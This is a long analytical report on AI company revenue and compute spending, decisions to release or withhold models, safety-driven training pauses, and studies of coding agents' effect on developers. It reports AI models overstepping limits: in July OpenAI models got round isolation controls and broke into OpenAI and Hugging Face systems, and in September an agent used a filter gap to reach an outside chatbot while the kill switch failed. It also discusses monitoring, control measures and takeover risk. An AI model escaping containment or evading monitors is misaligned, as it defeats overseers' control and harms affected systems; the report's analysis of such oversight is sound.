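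Revenue has grown fast enough to matter. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning their recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. The total tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026.

Since then, OpenAI's growth has stalled. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put its annualized revenue at $50 billion in early October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November and that the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below its own projections. OpenAI was releasing stronger models at the time, so better models don't guarantee more revenue.

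Competition probably explains some of this. Anthropic's revenue rose 45 per cent to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, growth that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers slow by the company's standards. He attributes the slow growth partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. If customers choose whichever model is currently best, some of the revenue a company gains from a better model comes from its rival. The loop is then weaker for the industry as a whole than it appears to the leading company.

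### How much investors pay

In 2025 investors paid for most of what both companies did. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, based on an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. Sales therefore covered 38 per cent of costs, and OpenAI covered the remaining $20.9 billion with investors' money or by means that used no cash, such as paying staff in shares. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute.

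Anthropic's position was similar. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion for 2025. If revenue was the $4.5 billion in Epoch AI's table, it covered at most 36 per cent of costs.

The two companies have since diverged. Anthropic published its prospectus for a stock market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. Citing the prospectus, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, nearly twice that expense. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash flow for those six months at positive $3.9 billion. He also calculates that the company has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion. Customers now pay for its current research, and investors'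 money is mostly a reserve for future chips.

Forlini puts second-quarter revenue at $11.6 billion and compute spending at $5.6 billion, or about $2.07 of revenue per dollar of compute. Subtracting those figures from the half-year totals gives a ratio of about $1.40 for the first quarter. The third-quarter ratio was about $1.70, if the compute spending of nearly $10 billion estimated by Josh You of Epoch AI covers the same costs. The ratio can fall because serving customers has become less profitable or because the company has moved chips to research, and the totals don't show which.

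Even so, Anthropic must have become much better at earning money from the chips that serve its customers. In 2025 it spent about 60 cents on compute for every dollar of sales. At that rate, serving customers in the second quarter of 2026 would have cost $7 billion, more than its total compute bill. Lower serving costs or higher prices evidently left compute for research that would otherwise have gone to serving the added sales.

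OpenAI still depends on investors. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. It can't pay for that from sales alone, because its annualized revenue was about $21 billion at the start of the year and its revenue for the whole of 2026 will be well below $50 billion. It raised $122 billion in March, according to Your AI Reference (2026).

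Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to buy far more compute than they can pay for today. Forlini puts Anthropic's commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion, and Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) gives $895 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI. The totals presumably differ because some include leases and later deals. Anthropic's $131 billion would cover about a sixth of Mowshowitz's figure, so the rest has to come from future customers or investors.

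A company can lose by ordering too little compute or too much. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, argues that Anthropic underestimated the growth in demand while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was accusing unnamed rivals of "YOLO-ing", or spending recklessly. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points to the opposite danger, that Anthropic must pay for the chips while its customers can leave at any time. Some contracts are more flexible. Either side could end Anthropic's first deal with SpaceX, worth $1.25 billion a month, on 90 days' notice.

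Disappointing sales would affect research in two stages. At first, the company would have chips it had to pay for but couldn't sell, so it might well use them for experiments. Later, it would have less money to replace them.

### Why companies automated coding first

Coding agents appealed to AI companies for several reasons. Businesses pay for them. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* attributes the success of Claude Code with large companies to its ability to reason through many steps of software development. Coding is also easier to train for than most office jobs because programs can check much of the work. And AI companies employ many programmers, so they can use the product themselves as soon as it works.

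No other product combines these advantages to the same degree. A model that drafts contracts might sell equally well, but its output would be harder to grade and it would do little for AI research. Few customers outside AI labs would buy a model that could only speed up training code, even though its output would be easy to grade and useful to the labs.

For Anthropic, automating research is itself a commercial aim. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as putting "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, at the core of the business plan, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Companies write prospectuses to persuade investors, so this one may exaggerate how central the idea is. Even so, shareholders will have bought into a company that told them it intends to automate its own research.

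Commercial pressure strongly favours automating the building and running of experiments, which takes much the same skills as ordinary software work. It does less to help automate research judgement. Customers would presumably pay well for an AI system that was good at choosing research projects, but companies have trouble training a model to do this or proving to buyers that it can.

Many products also use a lot of compute but do little for AI research. Most people who use AI every day do so for free, as Parekh notes, so they take up chips without directly paying for more. Image and video generation can be expensive to run, and laboratories learn little from it about automating their own work.

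Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which produce economic value. In their model, AI could become much better at improving algorithms while its usefulness to the rest of the economy grew slowly. Research would then accelerate without bringing in much more revenue, and an AI company would have to pay for its chips some other way. A company that depends on sales therefore has good reason to work on broad capabilities too, even if they don't help its researchers. Companies have mostly not had to choose between the two because coding is useful for both research and sales.

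### Demand for cheaper models

Customers don't always want the strongest model. Forrester reports that some organisations have already cut back on Claude Code because of its cost. Forrester expects Anthropic to prioritise lower costs over new capabilities in the near term, since public investors will want results. That would shift some effort away from the frontier, but research would still benefit because lower serving costs would also make research agents cheaper to run.

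Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to the pressure. A November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees, covered in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, found that American companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. Its examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor. The chairs consider this adoption a security risk and want to restrict it, so they had a reason to emphasise how widespread it was.

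If a free model is almost as good as last year's Claude or GPT, Anthropic and OpenAI can't charge much for last year's model. They have to earn their money during the months when their newest model is clearly better than the free ones. This encourages them to spend more on research and to release the results quickly. It also makes the revenue from each model less predictable, which is a problem for a company with twenty-year compute contracts.

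### Releasing a strong model or keeping it

A company that has trained a much better model can sell it, use it only for its own research, or do both. Selling it brings in revenue immediately. If half of Anthropic's compute served customers in the second quarter of 2026, which is only an assumption, each dollar spent on that compute brought in about four dollars of revenue on average. The last dollar spent probably brought in less, but a company would still need to expect a lot from its research to give up such sales. Releasing a model also brings in data from users and gives investors something to judge.

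Investors' influence at Anthropic will come more from their money than from their votes. According to its prospectus, the founders will control 50.1 per cent of the ordinary voting power, and a trust with no financial interest in the company can elect most of the board. Investors therefore couldn't force the company to release a model. But Anthropic has hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments and may need to raise more money from investors.

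The main commercial argument for keeping a model for internal use is that chips are scarce. A stronger model can attract so many customers that serving them takes chips from researchers who could use the model to build its successor. The rule of equal marginal value implies that a company should reserve more compute for itself as its agents get better at research, unless customers' willingness to pay rises just as fast. A model that could speed up research tenfold might be worth more in-house than any customer would pay.

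Releasing such a model would also help competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all buy Anthropic's models while developing their own, according to Forlini. They could use a Claude that was excellent at AI research to catch up with Anthropic, and other companies could train on its outputs. Keeping the model internal would keep it only partly secret, because the same three companies supply most of Anthropic's compute. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they may "gain insight" into how its business works and may put their own need for chips first. It plans to lease more data centres itself, paying $125 billion over five years, partly to depend less on these suppliers.

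A company can sell a smaller model distilled from a strong internal one, or release the strong model with some abilities reduced, rather than withhold it entirely or release it in full. Anthropic reduced abilities in Fable 5, deliberately limiting what it could do in frontier AI R&D. Whatever the motive, the limits let Anthropic sell the model widely without giving every rival the same help with AI research.

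Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, mainly because many employees doubted that the strongest models could be released safely. Commercial advantage was at most a secondary reason. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

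The report still matters for the pace of research. If a company withholds a model for safety reasons but lets its researchers use it, the chips that would have served customers become available for research, at least until the lost revenue becomes a problem. Outsiders would also see less of what AI can do. Parekh observes that the insiders raising the alarm already "live in the future" because they have far more AI compute than everyone else.

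So far the financial case for releasing models looks stronger than the case for keeping them internal. OpenAI's sales don't cover its costs, Anthropic is about to sell shares to the public, and both have promised to buy far more compute than their current revenue can support. A company can afford to keep its best model internal for a few months, particularly if it has $131 billion in reserve. But if it did so for several generations, it would be selling older models while rivals sold newer ones. This could change if internal research sped up enough for a few months' lead to become decisive, or if every leading company held back at once.

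### What money can relieve

Spending can ease a single company's chip shortage faster than it can ease the other constraints, as long as someone else has chips to rent out. SpaceX built data centres for its own AI models and now rents part of their capacity to Anthropic and Google. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic agreed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. These deals get Anthropic compute quickly but add nothing to the world's supply, which grows more slowly. Some of the capacity Anthropic has ordered will only start running between 2028 and 2031.

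How quickly a company can get more data depends on the kind. It can buy practice tasks quickly, although checking their quality takes longer. Records of how researchers think take longer still to collect, because the people whose work is worth recording are already busy, and paying them more doesn't give them more time.

Companies can also improve evaluation where a score exists by paying for repeated runs, audits and larger trials. Money helps much less with open-ended research, because a company can hire more expert reviewers but may still wait months to find out whether a research direction was worth choosing.

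Coordination responds slowly to commercial incentives, because new reviewers have to learn a project's code and aims before they are much use, and someone still has to invent better tools for coordinating agents. Waiting time responds least, because beyond a certain point extra chips don't shorten a training run.

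## Safety restrictions, training pauses and delayed releases

For safety reasons, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training, limited what their researchers could do with new models, and kept finished models from customers in the second half of 2026. How much these measures slow AI R&D depends on which step a company delays and how it uses its researchers and chips in the meantime.

### Three points at which a company can wait

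A company can pause a model's training, delay its use by staff for research and other work, or delay its release to customers. The risks differ at each stage. During training, the model's safety training is incomplete, and it takes a huge number of actions that nobody reviews individually. Once staff use it, it can access the company's source code and internal messages. After release, it has many more users, some of whom want to do harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, requires safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and also during development for models at the next level, "Critical".

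Delaying a model's release does not necessarily slow research, because the researchers already have the model and may gain the chips that would have served customers. If a company delays internal use, its researchers must work with the previous model for longer, but the company can still sell the new one. A training delay postpones everything that depends on that model, while researchers continue to use existing models and improve the plan for the next run. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every six months, a run delayed by six weeks would start with algorithms about 17 per cent more efficient than those available on the original date.

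### OpenAI's restrictions in summer 2026

In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got round the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that provides isolated spaces for running code during training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August.

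OpenAI then imposed a narrower restriction on 7 August, when early evidence suggested that Astra, then unreleased, might have Critical cyber capabilities. Researchers had to run Astra in more secure environments, which many projects were not ready to use. OpenAI reports that over the next week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analysed fell by a further 59.2 per cent. The number allocated to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall.

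The 17 per cent rise in chips on other models nearly offset the 59 per cent fall on Astra-class models because the other models had far more chips to begin with. These figures imply that, before the restriction, there were about 293 chips on other models for every 100 on Astra-class models. Afterwards, the 293 had risen to about 343 and the 100 had fallen to about 41. The Astra-class share therefore fell from roughly a quarter to a tenth, but the total number of chips fell by only about 2 per cent.

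This is good evidence that restricting one model mostly moves chips to other work if researchers are free to move them. The earlier shutdown, by contrast, affected a service that many projects shared, so researchers had fewer places to move their chips, and OpenAI's total compute for reinforcement learning dropped sharply.

The August figures are less informative about research progress. OpenAI had chosen to use those chips for Astra, so it presumably expected them to be more useful there. The loss would be small if researchers could test the same training methods on another model, but larger if they needed to learn how Astra itself behaved. Most of Astra's compute between 20 July and 6 August went to testing the new safety and security measures, so much of the work that shrank may not have been capabilities research. Some teams were probably still recovering from the July shutdown, in which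 case part of the rise for other models would have happened anyway. One week of data from one company is not enough to separate these effects.

Safeguards also take compute to run. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring system used about 20 per cent as much compute as the model activity it monitored. With a fixed number of chips, that leaves about 17 per cent less compute for the activity itself.

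### Pauses and delays since September

On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was practising web search found a gap in the internet address filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the kill switch failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

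During that pause OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited only weeks for a successor. Also on 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

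OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, set out rules for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Frontier training now runs without an internet connection, and a central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI may halt training or cancel a release if the evidence of safety is too weak.

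Anthropic announced its own measures on 30 November. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive said it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. The company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait doesn't apply to safety research.

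Outsiders can't easily tell how much the training delay slows Anthropic down. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asks whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another points out that Anthropic is also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. That could slow capabilities research more than the delay, since the chips set aside for pretraining can be used for other work.

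### Why six weeks might cost only a few days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a mathematical model of how AI progress would accelerate as AI takes over the research. Lifland (2026) used it in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

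The main assumption is that the rest of Anthropic's R&D continues. The company then loses only the extra help that the delayed model would have given its researchers. A simplified calculation, which is not the project's own, shows how this works. If the new model would make research s times as fast as the existing one does, and the company gets it T days late, then

delay to later progress = T × (1 − 1/s)

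| How much faster research goes with the new model | Cost of getting it 42 days late |
|---|---|
| 1.06 times | 2.4 days |
| 1.25 times | 8.4 days |
| 1.5 times | 14 days |
| 2 times | 21 days |
| Research can't continue without it | 42 days |

On this simple account, the delay would lose two to three days of progress if the new model made research about 5 to 8 per cent faster. The loss would be much larger if the new model were a big step forward, or if researchers could learn little more until they had it. It would approach six weeks if Anthropic also stopped its experiments and its work on algorithms, and it would grow if the company repeated the delay with every generation. A better training plan or extra experiments on the freed chips could recover some of the lost time.

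Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That can be true of competition for customers, who will get the next model later, even if the research behind it is delayed by only a few days.

In the AI Futures Project's model, the 14-day wait has a larger effect than a six-week delay if Anthropic keeps it up, because it applies to each new AI model. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's model to estimate how long such waits would postpone superintelligence.

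| Wait before each new model helps with capabilities research | Full automation of AI R&D (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures are medians with a wide spread. He generously assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

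Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might reach the dangerous level. If research stopped during each wait, six waits would add 84 days. Gould and Bostock get less than half of that because researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. The total delay can still exceed 14 days, since a two-week-old model falls further behind as progress speeds up.

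### Why one company's pause achieves little

A pause by one company can delay the most capable model in the world by no more than that company's lead over its nearest rival. Suppose the lead is three months. A six-week pause delays the frontier by six weeks, but a one-year pause delays it by only three months, because the rival catches up after three months and keeps going. If the two companies are level, a pause by one of them doesn't delay the frontier.

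Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If all the American companies paused together, they could therefore delay the frontier by about that much. The maximum delay may be somewhat longer, because companies that are behind learn partly from the leaders' models and would have less to copy.

A company that pauses alone can also help its competitors. Its customers and researchers may leave for rivals, which could rent any chips it gave up. Compute would then move between companies, much as it moved between models at OpenAI.

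In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which argues that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that he might seek a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for the laboratories to act together, with governments changing incentives and helping with monitoring.

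### What a joint slowdown would have to verify

OpenAI's August data suggest that companies could easily get round an agreement not to train one kind of model, even without breaking it, by using the chips for other research. Inspectors would need to check all the compute a company uses for AI R&D. Lifland prefers a cap on that total to rules that block a model once it reaches a certain capability without matching safeguards. A cap would be difficult to enforce, since companies can switch chips between serving customers and research. Measuring a data centre's electricity use wouldn't distinguish the two, so inspectors would need records of the jobs run on the chips.

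They would also need to watch continuously, because a company that used all its chips for one large training run might finish it in days, between monthly visits.

To enforce a waiting period, someone would instead have to check which models researchers are using, and for what. The companies would also have to agree on which models the rule covers. If it applied only to models that clearly advanced the frontier, a company could make many small improvements and argue that none of them qualified.

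Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators with roughly an employee's access, as Anthropic has begun to do. The evaluators could see job records and talk to staff, but they would find it hard to convince anyone else of their findings. Anthropic, for example, redacted key evidence from METR's assessment of the company. Rivals would have to trust evaluators who couldn't show them the proof, or governments would have to receive it in confidence.

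The companies also need a common measure of when to stop. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has proposed thresholds that developers could cross only after showing that their safeguards work, starting with how well people can monitor a model. One suggested measure is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity would be a poor threshold by itself because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI would combine it with other tests but has not yet said where the first threshold should be.

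An international agreement would need similar checks in both American and Chinese data centres. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would help in an emergency but wouldn't show what either country was training.

### The case for pausing anyway

Amodei opposes a complete halt to AI development because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. A reader of StanislavKrym's post defends this position with hypothetical odds. If Anthropic believes that things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when it leads and a 60 per cent chance when somebody else does, the reader argues, then it should expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely.

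The conclusion depends on the assumption that a pause wouldn't change what anyone else does. If a joint slowdown would raise the chance of success to 95 per cent, stopping alone would be the better choice as long as it had more than about a 57 per cent chance of leading to such a slowdown. Few people would put the chance that high for one company acting without warning. The chance could be higher if the US government paused all American development as an opening offer.

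That is close to what Lifland recommends. He would pause AI R&D as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Amodei appears to think that a domestic slowdown could be enough. The two disagree about pausing largely because they disagree about how hard alignment is. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, and thinks AI systems could take control within 6 to 12 months.

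Smaller pauses can be worthwhile even if they barely delay dangerous capabilities. Anthropic is using its six-week pause to set up protections for the next model's weights before training produces them. The same work would be less useful afterward. Lifland also values the 14-day wait as practice for longer ones.

A company's example may also influence its rivals. Amodei says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, those companies become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic, by competing to lead, also draws its rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence, with safety standards he considers badly inadequate.

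If the AI Futures Project's estimate is right, a six-week training delay sets Anthropic's research back by only two or three days, so competition is a weak excuse for skipping the security work. But a delay that slows research so little can't provide the extra years that Lifland thinks alignment needs.

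## Coding agents outside AI companies

Outsiders can rarely check what AI companies report about their own researchers. But these companies also sell their coding agents, and several groups have measured how the agents affect ordinary developers' work. Although these studies cover software work rather than AI research, they follow the work further than the companies' reports do, from writing code to releasing software to whether anyone uses it.

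### How fast agents are spreading

Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, in which 47 per cent of developers used AI tools every day. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a share of over 70 per cent for 2026. These surveys count any AI tool, including chatbots and autocomplete.

The most detailed figures on agents concern OpenAI's Codex. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, report that its weekly active users increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put the total at more than 5 million in early June. Adoption outside OpenAI was still far behind adoption by its own staff:

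| In the weeks before 11 June 2026 | Individual accounts | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ChatGPT and Codex users who used Codex | under 1% | 17.3% | nearly all |
| Codex's share of the tokens that the two products wrote | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a saved workflow ("skill") | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

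A few heavy users account for most of the activity. Among engineers with organisational accounts, Codex produced 88 per cent of all tokens, but its share for the average engineer was only 27 per cent, because many engineers didn't use it at all. More than 10 per cent of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week.

People also gave agents larger tasks. In December 2025, 2.1 per cent of individual Codex users made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6 per cent did. An OpenAI model estimated these times from the text of the requests, so the figures show what people asked for, whether or not Codex completed the task. The percentage also rises when people use Codex more often. If one request in a hundred is that long, someone who makes five requests a month has a 5 per cent chance of making at least one, and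 someone who makes thirty has a 26 per cent chance.

OpenAI sells Codex and employed or paid everyone who wrote the study. The Next Web points out that every number comes from the company. User counts are fairly hard to get wrong, but they don't measure the quality of the work. The study also covers only OpenAI's products, so a developer who switches from Claude Code to Codex looks like a new user of agents.

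### One company's attempt to double its output

He and colleagues studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a public target in June 2025. Engineers were to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the main version. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code and did not limit their use.

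The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, average monthly output more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

Other things changed that year too, so He and colleagues compared each developer's change in output with the change among co-workers whose use of AI stayed the same. They could do this because developers started using AI in different months. If co-workers' output rises by 10 per cent in a month and a new AI user's rises by 25 per cent, the estimated effect of AI is about 14 per cent (1.25 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 1.14). By this measure, output rose about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and reached 1.46 times its previous level as the developer used it more.

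The rest of the increase occurred among both AI users and non-users, mostly in early 2026. AI may have caused some of it, such as by providing automated reviewers that sped up everyone's work. He and colleagues therefore put AI's effect between about 1.5 and 2.09 times. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose how much to use AI, and productive developers may have chosen to use it more. Two methods that compare new users only with people who hadn't yet started gave average gains of 14 and 18 per cent, with wide margins of error. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

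The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that engineers under pressure did not split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. The engineers were therefore probably not gaming the target, though longer pull requests may partly reflect wordier code.

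Reviewers had trouble keeping up. The company's total number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company relied on automated review to fill the gap:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
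| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. This is reassuring but fairly weak evidence about quality, because people reverse a change only if they notice a fault and decide not to patch it instead. With fewer people reading the code, faults could take longer to find. The study had no data on outages or on how hard the code had become to maintain.

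### From code to releases and downloads

Merged code is useful only if it ends up in software people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used public activity and Microsoft's internal records to find out when each developer first adopted an AI tool.

Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. Present-day non-users would have made a worse comparison, since many of them probably use AI privately. Other changes between the two years could look like effects of AI, so the researchers checked for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI.

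The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of related changes.

| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the later stages, where people still have to review the code, combine it with other changes and decide when the software is ready. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between incoming code and this later effort at 0.25, which makes the two strong complements.

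In their model, if the supply of incoming code is multiplied by A and effort at the next stage stays the same, output at that stage is multiplied by

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

Here θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on incoming code. An elasticity of 0.25 means ρ = −3. If θ = 0.5, doubling the incoming code raises the next stage's output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26 per cent.

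The model doesn't account for developers spending less time writing code and more time reviewing it, which would preserve more of the gain. Some of the shrinkage may also have causes other than bottlenecks. If AI uses more lines to do the same job, the first row of the table exaggerates the gain. A team that publishes a new version every month will still make twelve releases a year even if each contains twice as many improvements. Projects started with the newest agents may not have reached a release yet. If these explanations matter, human effort is less of a bottleneck than an elasticity of 0.25 implies.

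Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply on Apple's and Chrome's stores but hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not grow on any of the four, and a rising share of new apps had almost no users.

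The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet. People also have limited time for apps, so even good new ones may mostly take users from each other. These explanations don't apply to software that companies write for themselves, which the study doesn't cover and where agents may be most useful.

### What developers believe about their speed

A randomised trial avoids the problem that keen or productive developers are more likely to choose AI. METR's first trial tested the tools of early 2025, so it is now mainly of historical interest. It involved 16 experienced open-source developers. They worked on 246 real issues in projects they knew well, according to *The 3x is a feeling*, an article about METR's findings. For each issue, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

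METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points, which means they thought AI had made them roughly 20 per cent faster.

Other early trials found gains. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) combined three company experiments involving 4,867 developers. Developers given an AI autocomplete tool completed 26 per cent more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more. METR's result may have been so different because its participants were experts on mature projects.

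METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial finished tasks in 18 per cent less time with AI, and new participants in 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable, because some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it.

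Holding back a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each without AI and 4.5 hours with it, and two that take 20 hours each without AI and two hours with it. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 40. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the measured saving is 10 per cent instead of 50. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low and is redesigning the study.

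Surveys avoid this recruitment problem because nobody has to give up AI. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of the value of their work with AI was lower, at 1.4 to 2 times its value without AI, depending on how METR worded the question.

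AI can speed up work more than it increases the work's value, because people use it to build extras that a project hardly needs, such as an interactive dashboard. Respondents also have to imagine how last month would have gone without AI. The developers in the first trial badly misjudged AI's effect, even though they had recently worked both with and without it.

The survey contains other signs of exaggeration. The answers to two of METR's questions about value should have matched but didn't. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could inspect public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

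Respondents may not be typical either, since only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied. The survey is weaker evidence of how much AI helps technical workers than of their belief that it helps, and helps more than it did a year ago. The same caution applies to the fourfold median in Anthropic's staff poll and to economic models that rely on reported gains, such as Cunningham and colleagues' model, which is calibrated with engineers' reported uplift. METR suggests that companies prioritize surveying managers or productivity researchers, whose answers may be better grounded and less biased than those of individual staff.

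### Why firms adopt at different speeds

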